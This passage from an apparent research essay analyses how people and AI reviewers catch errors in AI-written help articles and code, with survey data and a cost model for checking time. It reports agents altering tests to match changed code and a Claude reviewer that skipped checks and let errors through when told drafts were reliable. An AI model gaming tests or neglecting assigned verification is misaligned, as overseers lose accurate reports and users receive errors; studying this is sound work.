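Part of this effect would occur with a human suggestion too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved an 8. In this group, teachers chose grades that were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they believed a colleague had proposed the 5, and 1.6 points away if they believed an AI system had. After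 statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the average distance from the fair grade by 22%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no detectable difference.

The AI label made these teachers somewhat worse at correcting a harsh grade, but they left much of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had given the grade. The label had the strongest effect on younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the kind of people a company might well choose to review its AI output.

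A 20-hour course on AI did not stop physicians from being misled by errors in AI suggestions, according to a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician. The 44 physicians, who had all completed the course, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

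People also tend to defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The help articles are easier to verify because a reviewer can open the product and try the steps. But a reviewer who has only the article and a 300-page manual may decide the article is probably right.

### Editing that leaves the facts alone

Confident, fluent writing may make automation bias worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but not yet directly tested. Steven Rosenbaum's book, in which 26 faulty quotes survived five rounds of editing, illustrates how this could happen. His editors and proofreaders questioned citations and caught errors such as web addresses that didn't work, but Rosenbaum writes that some errors that "read cleanly" survived. A New York Times reporter uncovered the problem after asking for the source of a single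 quote.

Rosenbaum also believes that AI changed some quotes during editing because it "felt it could improve" them. If so, an editor could have checked a quote against its source and approved it before a later revision made it false. Checking facts before a model polishes the prose is therefore risky unless someone rechecks every passage that changed.

Reviewing for style can also give a team false confidence about facts. Suppose a draft says "You will have a period of 60 days in which to restore a file", but customers have only 30 days. An editor might shorten the sentence to "You have 60 days to restore a file" without noticing the error. The document history would then show that a human had worked on the sentence, and the team might assume that someone had checked the number. To prevent this, the team could record separately who edited an article and who tested its instructions.

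### Rare errors and tired readers

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

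Reading an article is a different task, but Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect among their physicians. They thought the physicians might have become less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were fine. If so, reviewers could catch a smaller share of the errors when the model is better. Fewer errors would still get through unless that share fell enough to cancel the improvement.

Reviewers may also stay alert only briefly after an obvious failure. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task where the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. AI reviewers can behave similarly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), three in four checked nothing when the error rate was 2%.

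A team can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors in articles. Planting one in every second article would give a result quickly, but the catch rate would probably be higher than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. If the team planted errors in 3% of articles, the same rate as real errors, the reviewer would have to read about 670 articles to see 20 planted errors. The best compromise is probably to scatter a few through the normal work over several months.

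Fatigue is harder to separate from the other causes. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and fatigue is one of several reasons for errors. Fagan's limit of two hours per meeting and Western Electric's warning about tired inspectors also suggest that fatigue contributes to errors, but neither establishes when someone reviewing help articles should stop. A team could find out by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of the day.

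### Omissions

Omissions are not visible in the text, and they can carry over into other documents. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that a symptom missing from a clinical note can also be missing from every later document that draws on the note. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody can find the omissions in a legal draft just by reviewing it. If a draft leaves out an important precedent, a reviewer can discover this only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do.

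The claim is a little too strong, because an expert may know what to expect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* notes that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. Physicians know that a reply to a patient with signs of a blood clot should mention urgent care. Similarly, a support agent who has helped customers with lost files might expect an article about restoring them to mention overwriting, while a copy editor probably wouldn't.

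*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. When omissions are this common, they could make up most of the errors that reviewers miss, even if reviewers catch them as often as other errors.

### A second reader

The earlier estimate that two readers would leave about 10 of the 60 faulty articles is right only if the second reader is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. In that case, two readers who each catch 60% of errors would both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them and together catch 84%. But the errors the first reader misses are usually harder for the second reader too, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

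Suppose that 30 of the 60 errors are easy, such as the missing menu, and each reader catches 90% of them. The other 30 are hard, such as missing warnings, and each reader catches only 30%. Each reader still catches 60% overall, but the pair now does worse:

- Both readers miss an easy error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so about 0.3 easy errors remain.
- Both readers miss a hard error 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so about 14.7 hard errors remain.

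The second reader found only 9 of the 24 errors that the first one missed, so about 15 are left rather than 10, and the pair's catch rate is 75%. Nearly all the remaining errors are omitted warnings, and a third reader of the same kind would miss most of those too.

Panko's students caught 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% in groups of three. Three independent readers who each caught 63% would together catch 95%. The groups may have caught fewer because their members tended to miss the same errors, or because they talked each other out of reporting errors that one of them had noticed.

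A second reader is therefore more useful if they work differently from the first. One person could compare each article with the manual, and the other could follow the article's steps in the product without having seen the manual.

### Estimating the errors that both readers missed

Having two readers work separately also lets the team estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a new catch have marks.

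Suppose one reader finds 20 serious errors, another finds 18, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reader found 12 of the second reader's 18, which suggests a catch rate of two-thirds. If 20 errors are two-thirds of the total, the total is 30. In general,

estimated total = (first reader's errors × second reader's errors) / errors that both found = (20 × 18)/12 = 30

Together, the readers found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different errors, so about 4 remain unseen. Unlike planting errors, this method uses only real mistakes. The readers must not see each other's marks, and someone has to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error.

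The estimate is sensitive to the number of errors that appear on both lists. With 15 on both, the estimated total would be 24, including 1 unseen error, and with 9 it would be 40, including 11 unseen.

A bigger problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. In the example with 30 easy and 30 hard errors, the two readers find 36 each, and about 27 errors are on both lists, 24 of them easy. The formula gives 36 × 36/27 = 48 errors in total. Since the readers have found 45 different errors, the team would conclude that only 3 remain, when 15 do.

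The team can reduce this bias by making a separate estimate for each type of error. In the example, this would correctly give about 30 easy errors and about 30 hard ones. But the two lists would have only about three hard errors in common, so the estimate for hard errors would be very imprecise. Both estimates would still miss errors that neither reader could notice, such as a wrong time limit that also appears in the manual. The safest approach is to treat the estimated number of unseen errors as a minimum.

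The estimate will instead be too high if one reader looks mainly for wrong facts and the other mainly for missing warnings, because their lists will have little in common. To use this formula, a team should give both readers the same job, even though they would find more errors with different ones.

### Aids that help reviewers

Highlighting suspicious passages seems to help reviewers catch errors. *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole) describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture in which people used AI output to write two short company profiles. The 140 participants were all Accenture research staff (Fortune, 2024). Some saw plain text. Others saw colours that marked possible errors or material that matched the prompt and other sources, with a list of points from the prompt that the output had left out. The group with two kinds of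 highlighting caught more errors and omissions than the group with none, and didn't take much longer.

People who benefited from the highlights were no more likely than people who didn't to say that the highlights had made them more accurate. So a team testing a tool like this should measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of asking them whether the tool helps. The test should include some errors that the tool doesn't highlight, because reviewers might start to skip unmarked text.

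Telling reviewers what they missed may help even more. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results for their first three solutions. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though their confidence barely changed. The experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A team that plants errors can easily give this kind of feedback because it knows which ones each reviewer missed.

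Links to sources are promising but less well tested. After their experiment, Small and colleagues worked with the software's maker to add citations to the facts in each AI draft, so that physicians can look up the original note. If people defer more when checking is hard, making it easier should help, but the team didn't measure the effect. Explanations from the model are not a good substitute for links. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

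The evidence for checklists is weaker than their popularity suggests. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili (1995) had reviewers look for faults in software requirements using a general checklist, no particular method, or a set of questions about one class of fault. Reviewers with the checklist did no better than those with no method. Reviewers with the specific questions found about 35% more faults than the others and were no worse at finding faults their questions didn't cover. For the help articles, "Is the article complete?" is a general checklist question. A more specific task would be to list everything the customer could lose by following the steps, then look for a warning about each one.

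## What software teams do in practice

Many teams leave a large share of AI-written output unread. Teams that ship AI-written code usually have a record of each pull request, so researchers can count how many were reviewed. The evidence is weaker for text that customers read, such as help articles or chatbot replies, because it comes mostly from what teams say in interviews and surveys.

### Teams whose customers read the output

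For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, such as software that transcribes clinical conversations. Twelve began with "vibe checks", meaning they tried the product and formed an impression. Fifteen consulted experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers, and 17 collected feedback from users. Only three used an LLM to judge output, though the interviews took place in early 2025 and this has probably become more common since.

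A vibe check can be careful. One designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, considered whether each reply would sound right aloud, and recorded marks in a "gigantic spreadsheet". Eleven participants had tried to turn their habits into a repeatable process, but most had not got as far as they wanted.

The larger surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the answers. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) covers a survey of 1,048 people that the investment firm Amplify ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Informal vibe review was still the most common way to evaluate a product. LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing AI agents, found in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used LLM judges. These percentages seem to cover only organisations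 that run evaluations. According to KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview*, 89% of LangChain's respondents could monitor what their agents did, but only 52.4% tested them on prepared examples.

A team that reads every answer and a team that reads ten a month would both report "human review" in such a survey. There are few figures on how many outputs teams read or whether a bad result can stop a release. Ten of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed said they had to campaign inside their companies to get evaluation prioritized, which suggests that reviewers often can't block a release on their own authority. The Washington Post launched its podcast product even though its testers had failed most of the scripts.

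Teams seem to be stricter when a model takes actions, such as changing a customer's record. Notion (2026) reports, from the same survey as Yaron, that among teams using agents, 65% let them change data with a human in the loop, 25% gave them full autonomy, and 10% let them only read data. As with any sign-off, an approval doesn't show that the person read what they approved.

### Agent-written code with no recorded review

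A coding agent is a model that can write code, run it and open a pull request with little help. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. All were in code repositories that at least 100 users had bookmarked. The study compares agents' pull requests with people's in the repositories where the data included both.

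| Recorded reviews | By agents, all repositories | By agents, shared repositories | By people, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 20,621 (61%) | 2,781 (29%) | 1,924 (35%) |
| Only agents reviewed | 7,625 | 3,939 | 1,932 |
| Only people reviewed | 1,316 | 552 | 920 |
| Both reviewed | 4,034 | 2,344 | 798 |
| At least one human review (calculated here) | 5,350 (16%) | 2,896 (30%) | 1,718 (31%) |

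In the first column, 61% of agent-written changes had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed well over half of the 12,975 that did. But in the shared repositories, people reviewed almost the same share of agent-written and human-written changes. Much of the 61% therefore seems to reflect which projects agents work in, and many of those projects may review few changes of any kind. The clearer difference is that human-written changes were about three times as likely to have only human reviewers.

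A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a developer who reads every line an agent wrote and merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it unread. The record can also make human scrutiny look greater than it was. Duma and colleagues counted remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, and 28% of the 11,118 human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check.

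*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of public projects over time and counted only merged changes. The share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written changes. Developers may have become more careful, or they may have started using agents for work that people were already reviewing.

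This trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same data, the developer who asked the agent for a change was the only person to examine it in 40.1% of cases. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Under Willison's rule, this developer's reading would be the check that comes before review.

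AI companies review more of their public code, but the pattern is similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations and counts only formal reviews by a person other than the author. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use had such a review, and the rate for changes with those signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

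### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

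Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier percentages held in early 2025, the number of these with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

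The company didn't give AI-written code lighter treatment. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

### What reverts miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. Each developer made more reverts than before, but the total number of pull requests grew faster. If the company had started merging much worse code, its developers might have had to undo a larger share of it.

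This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. But a serious error can reach customers without leading to a revert. Suppose a developer merges a change that makes restored files overwrite newer copies without asking. Some customers lose work, and most don't report it. Three weeks later, another developer adds a warning box instead of reverting the change. Reverts also don't show whether code has become harder to understand and change.

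The researchers also looked for bug fixes that followed AI-written changes. After such a change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. But the researchers couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files. They estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have repaired new mistakes, or developers might finally have had time to fix old ones.

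Other measures of quality give conflicting results. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 243% as teams moved from low to high AI use. He warns that Faros sells products to such teams. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written changes with the same number by people in open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs than the people's, and possibly less likely. But people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which should have been easier to get right. Neither result shows what will happen if a company stops reading difficult changes.

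### Merge rates after AI and human review

Some researchers judge reviews by whether the change was merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written pull requests whose reviewers had left comments but no formal decision. Developers merged 127 of the 281 with comments only from AI reviewers (45%) and 804 of the 1,176 with comments only from people (68%).

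The paper concludes that AI reviewers can't replace human ones, but the two percentages don't show which kind of review is better. People may comment mainly on changes they want and leave the rest to AI reviewers, in which case the unwanted changes would have gone unmerged whatever the AI reviewers wrote. A careless reviewer can also have a higher merge rate than a good one, because the good reviewer stops more bad changes. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, researchers would have to assign similar changes at random to human or AI reviewers and count the errors each missed.

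Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that unhelpful AI comments led developers to abandon pull requests. Judging by keywords, 59 of 98 abandoned pull requests with only AI comments had few comments about serious problems. But the comments on the 127 that developers merged may have been just as unhelpful, and the researchers didn't check them.

The paper also contrasts its result with a claim by Qodo, which sells AI review, that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. Both figures can be true. Qodo's measures how often people don't comment, which may be because the AI found everything, they approved the change without comment, or they never looked.

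### How reviewers choose what to read

Reviewers with too much to read have to choose what to check closely. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 47% said it had become more common and 19% said less common.

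To cope, 57% concentrated on selected parts of a change. Some 41% first decided whether to read it closely, wait for the author to improve it or skip it, and 36% gave riskier changes more attention. Most also used AI to help them review, and 78% of those asked thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. But people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up. If anything, they had slightly more trouble, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it.

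Reviewers used to save time by trusting colleagues who usually wrote good code. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because even a good programmer may have submitted an agent's code without reading it closely. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift among 239 practitioners in 31 countries. When reviewing AI-written changes, they gave less weight to the author's record and more to the size of the change and the skill of the person who prompted the model.

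### The evidence they want from authors

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of respondents wanted more evidence for an AI-written change than for a human-written one. For AI-written code, 55.2% said their own reasoning through the critical cases would be enough to approve a change, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. They relied less on test coverage when the code was AI-written. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

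These are reports of what people think they would do, and they may be less strict in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

When Newman and colleagues asked which practices had helped most, the top answer was having authors or their tools check a change before submitting it, which 27% placed among their two most helpful. Explaining what the author was trying to achieve came second, at 26%. This supports the view that the producing team should check its own work, although the survey measured opinions, not errors. Missing evidence was also a problem before AI. In the same survey, 40% said that changes arrived without proof of adequate testing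 at least half the time, but as many people thought this had become rarer as thought it had become more common.

### What reviewers consider fair

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of the same size that asked when an AI-written change deserves a reviewer's time. Respondents didn't reject changes merely because a model had written them. They wanted a limited change with a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code once it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the author's work, and the paper calls this extra work "reviewability debt".

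Judging the contribution rather than the tool seems fair to newcomers, who may use AI heavily and still understand what they submit. Respondents cared more about how a newcomer behaved during the review than about their profile reputation. Reviewers can't tell how much effort went into a change, but they can ask the contributor why it works and see whether they reply.

Strict rules can still keep newcomers out. The paper cites an analysis of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of the changes that weren't merged may have been poor. Few projects have written rules on AI yet. In another study the paper cites, 118 of 1,000 popular repositories had an AI policy. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their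 use of AI.

Complaints about inconsiderate authors may come mostly from the busiest reviewers. Newman and colleagues chose many of their interviewees for their heavy workloads, and these interviewees described authors who passed review comments to an AI agent and took no responsibility for the result. In the wider survey, only 13% of respondents felt that authors disrespected their time at least half the time, and more said this had become rarer (31%) than more common (22%).

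### Why prose has no equivalent of a software test

Software teams can leave some code unread partly because they can test it automatically. Suppose a developer changes the feature that restores deleted files. A test can create a file, delete it, restore it and compare the result with the original. It takes perhaps a second, gives a clear pass or fail, and runs again after every later change. If someone later breaks the feature, the team can find out before any customer notices.

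A test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to specify. The test above would pass even if restoring a file destroyed a newer copy, because it never creates a newer copy. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke how people view their mail almost all the time. The team realised this only after merging the fix. Agents can also change the tests. Osmani advises reading those changes more carefully than the code, because an agent may alter what the program does and then "fix" the test to match.

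A program has nothing as simple to compare in the help articles. Suppose the correct sentence is "You have 30 days to restore a file." Older scoring methods such as BLEU and ROUGE count how many words or phrases a text shares with a reference sentence like that one. They would score "You have 60 days to restore a file," which is wrong but shares seven of its eight words with the reference, above "Deleted files can be recovered for a month," which is roughly right but shares only the word "a." According to Van der Maden and colleagues, a basic obstacle to testing outputs is that there is no automatic way to establish that two of them mean the same thing. An LLM judge can compare meanings, but it also makes errors, which the team then has to measure.

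A failed software test also gives the developer a specific behaviour to investigate. But many of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had evaluation results they couldn't act on, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". The teams knew an answer was bad, but not whether the prompt, the documents the system had looked up or the model had caused it. If a help article gives the wrong time limit, someone may have to check the manual, the prompt and several other articles to find out why.

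A script can still look for missing menus and check an article's links. If the company keeps its time limits in a database, the script can also check every time limit in the article against it. But it can't test for omissions in general. A documentation team that publishes a third of its articles unread therefore has less protection than a software team that merges a third of its changes unread, even if both use the same AI reviewer.

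## When another hour of checking is worth its cost

A documentation team without automatic tests has to spend reviewers' time to protect against errors. An hour of checking is worthwhile if it prevents more than an hour of trouble later. *Counting the Bandages*, by independent researcher Solomon Lijo, turns this idea into a formula that measures both the checking and the trouble in minutes.

### The threshold and the best checking time

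The calculation needs four numbers:

- *q* is the error rate, here the chance that a draft contains an error that matters.
- κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error that is present.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds.
- *c* is the time an escaped error costs later.

For the help articles, *q* is 3%. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 minutes and *c*, the time it takes to fix an escaped error, at 600 minutes.

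Checking has diminishing returns. A reviewer who spends *V* minutes on a faulty article finds the error with probability

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

which is 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. The curve comes from search theory and appears in a 1946 US Navy report.

The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q*/κ, and finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes. The first minute therefore pays for itself only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ is greater than 1, or in other words if the error rate is above the threshold

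*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

Each further minute saves less than the one before, because the reviewer has probably already found any error that was there. The reviewer should stop when another minute saves exactly one minute:

*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ × e^(−*V*/κ) = 1, so *V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

At an error rate of 3%, this gives 5 × ln(3.54), or about 6 minutes per article. Here is what different checking times would cost for all 2,000 articles.

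| Minutes per article | Serious errors that escape, out of 60 | Hours of checking | Total hours, including repairs and escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 600 |
| 3 | 33 | 100 | 434 |
| 6.3 | 17 | 211 | 387 |
| 10 | 8 | 333 | 423 |
| 20 | 1 | 667 | 687 |

Checking each article for 20 minutes would catch almost everything, but it would cost more than not checking at all.

The result is sensitive to κ. If a reviewer had to work through every step in the product and took an hour on average to find an error, the threshold would be about 10%, and articles with a 3% error rate wouldn't be worth checking. A team can estimate κ by planting errors. If its reviewers find 60% of them in 5 minutes per article, κ is about 5.5 minutes. The cost of an escaped error is harder to measure, so the team usually has to guess it.

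### Why a better model makes the work faster but not cleaner

If a reviewer stops checking at the best time, the share of drafts that still contain an error, *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), equals *q*†, whatever the original error rate was. With a model that makes errors in 30% of its drafts, the reviewer should check each draft for about 18 minutes, and with a 3% error rate for about 6. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review.

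A reviewer stops checking when the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute. That level of risk depends on the cost of checking and the cost of an error, so a better draft shortens the review but doesn't reduce the errors released. This changes once the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. The reviewer then stops checking and every error is released, so released quality improves as the model does.

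Above the threshold, a team can reduce escaped errors by making errors easier to find. If linking each claim to the right page of the manual cuts κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold falls to 0.42% and the best checking time falls to about 5 minutes. Escaped errors in the 2,000 articles then fall from 17 to about 8.

Before it stops checking, a team needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence requires checking about 3/*q*† drafts and finding no errors. The exact number here is 352 drafts, or 588 if the reviewer catches only 60% of errors. A model with a true error rate of only 0.2% can still fail this test, since there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 352 drafts contains an error.

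### The cost of trusting the model too much

A reviewer has to estimate the error rate and may get it wrong. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do, the reviewer spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12 minutes, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Counting the later damage, this underestimate wastes 33.5 minutes per draft overall. A reviewer who overestimates by the same factor, and thinks every draft contains an error, wastes only 7 minutes per draft.

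In general, believing that the error rate is *m* times lower than it is costs

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per draft. For a reviewer who thinks it is *m* times higher, replace *m* with 1/*m*.

The formula for over-trust holds only while the reviewer still does some checking. A reviewer who thinks the help articles have an error rate of 0.3% won't check them at all, and so loses the whole benefit of checking, which is 6.4 minutes per article. One who thinks the rate is 30% wastes 7 minutes per article. For these articles, misjudging the rate by a factor of ten is about equally bad in either direction. When the rate is misjudged by a factor of two, trusting too much is still worse, losing 1.5 minutes per article compared with 1 minute for trusting too little.

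Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different model, in which workers divide limited time among projects. If workers overrate the AI, a more capable system can reduce their total output, because they cut their own effort too much. If they underrate it, a more capable system still helps, but more slowly.

Lijo tested how over-trust affects AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short briefs containing nine figures about three companies, and could look up the company filings one line at a time. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The true rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it let no wrong figures through in 40 briefs. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the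 40, and a wrong figure got through in 9 (22.5%). By the values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief, but the errors it missed did 135 minutes of damage.

The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all the damage came from not looking. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

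This evidence comes from one AI model, not from people. The model's instructions stated the costs explicitly, and it mostly checked either every line or none instead of adjusting its effort gradually to match the formula. Still, a team that uses an AI reviewer should be careful about telling it that the drafts are usually good.

The experiment also included a review that wasn't worth doing. A cheaper model wrote 140 briefs, none with planted errors, and all were correct. Its error rate is therefore below 2.1% with 95% confidence, less than the 4.5% at which a full check breaks even. The reviewer still checked every line of the 20 briefs it received and found nothing to correct.

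### Which results depend on the assumptions

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that reviewers fix it correctly, and that they never object to a correct passage. He also assumes that reviewers decide in advance how long to check and use all of that time, and that their chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve.

The formula for the best checking time and the constant escape rate both require that curve. Lijo tried curves on which errors become easier or harder to find as the search continues, and neither result held. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the escape rate is only roughly constant. It is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong and 0.84% when 2% are, so slightly more errors escape with a better model. For any curve, reviewers who overrate the model never check longer than those who know its true error rate, and never let fewer errors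 through.

Real reviewers also miss some errors however long they look, such as a wrong time limit that also appears in the manual. Suppose a fifth of all errors are like this. The escape rate is then about 0.85% plus a fifth of the error rate, or 2.8% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 1.4% for one that is wrong 3% of the time, so a better model does leave fewer errors in the released work. But people tend to miss rare errors, so κ would rise as the model improved, which would counteract this gain.

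### Who pays for an escaped error

Suppose 1,000 customers follow a faulty article and each loses 2 minutes. Together they lose 2,000 minutes, so the threshold falls to 0.25% and the best checking time doubles to about 12 minutes.

But suppose the producing team loses only 30 of those minutes, when a few customers contact its support staff. A team that counts only its own losses has a threshold of 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. With an error rate of 3%, it won't check. Here are the time totals for all 2,000 articles.

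| | Hours for the team | Hours for customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 |
| About 12 minutes per article | 425 | 165 | 590 |

Checking saves 1,410 hours overall but takes the team an extra 395, so a team could skip it without being careless or wrong about the model. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) similarly concludes that an employee who loses less from a mistake than the employer does will rationally check too little, and that overconfidence in the AI makes this worse.

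*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes the work of reviewing unchecked AI-written code as an externality, the economic term for a burden that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. Checking doesn't remove all of that burden. In October 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said that invented security reports had largely disappeared but that accurate AI-assisted ones were still arriving in large numbers.

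Office workers describe the same transfer of work. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees about good and bad practice when coworkers send them AI-assisted work. Of those whose answers were analysed, 63.6% expected the sender to read and check the work first, and 18.9% said that when senders skip checking or editing, they pass that work on to the reader.

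The time a single colleague loses is hard to pin down. In a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 US employees reported spending just under two hours on each piece of poor AI-generated work (Fortune, 2025). According to AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, that is only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. With κ and *R* as before, a loss of two hours gives a threshold of 4.5%, and a loss of 20 minutes gives 50%. Two hours is closer to the figure a sender needs when deciding whether to check, but it is probably too high, because even a good document takes time to read.

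Counting minutes also treats all readers alike, although some are much less able to spot a mistake. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call the expertise and effort this takes the "judgement burden". They studied AI-generated study materials that a tutor had checked at a British university. About three-quarters of the average gain in exam marks came from the lowest fifth of marks. This fits the idea that checking helps weaker students most, but no group received unchecked materials, so extra study materials of any kind might have had the same effect.

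### Making the reviewer's incentives match

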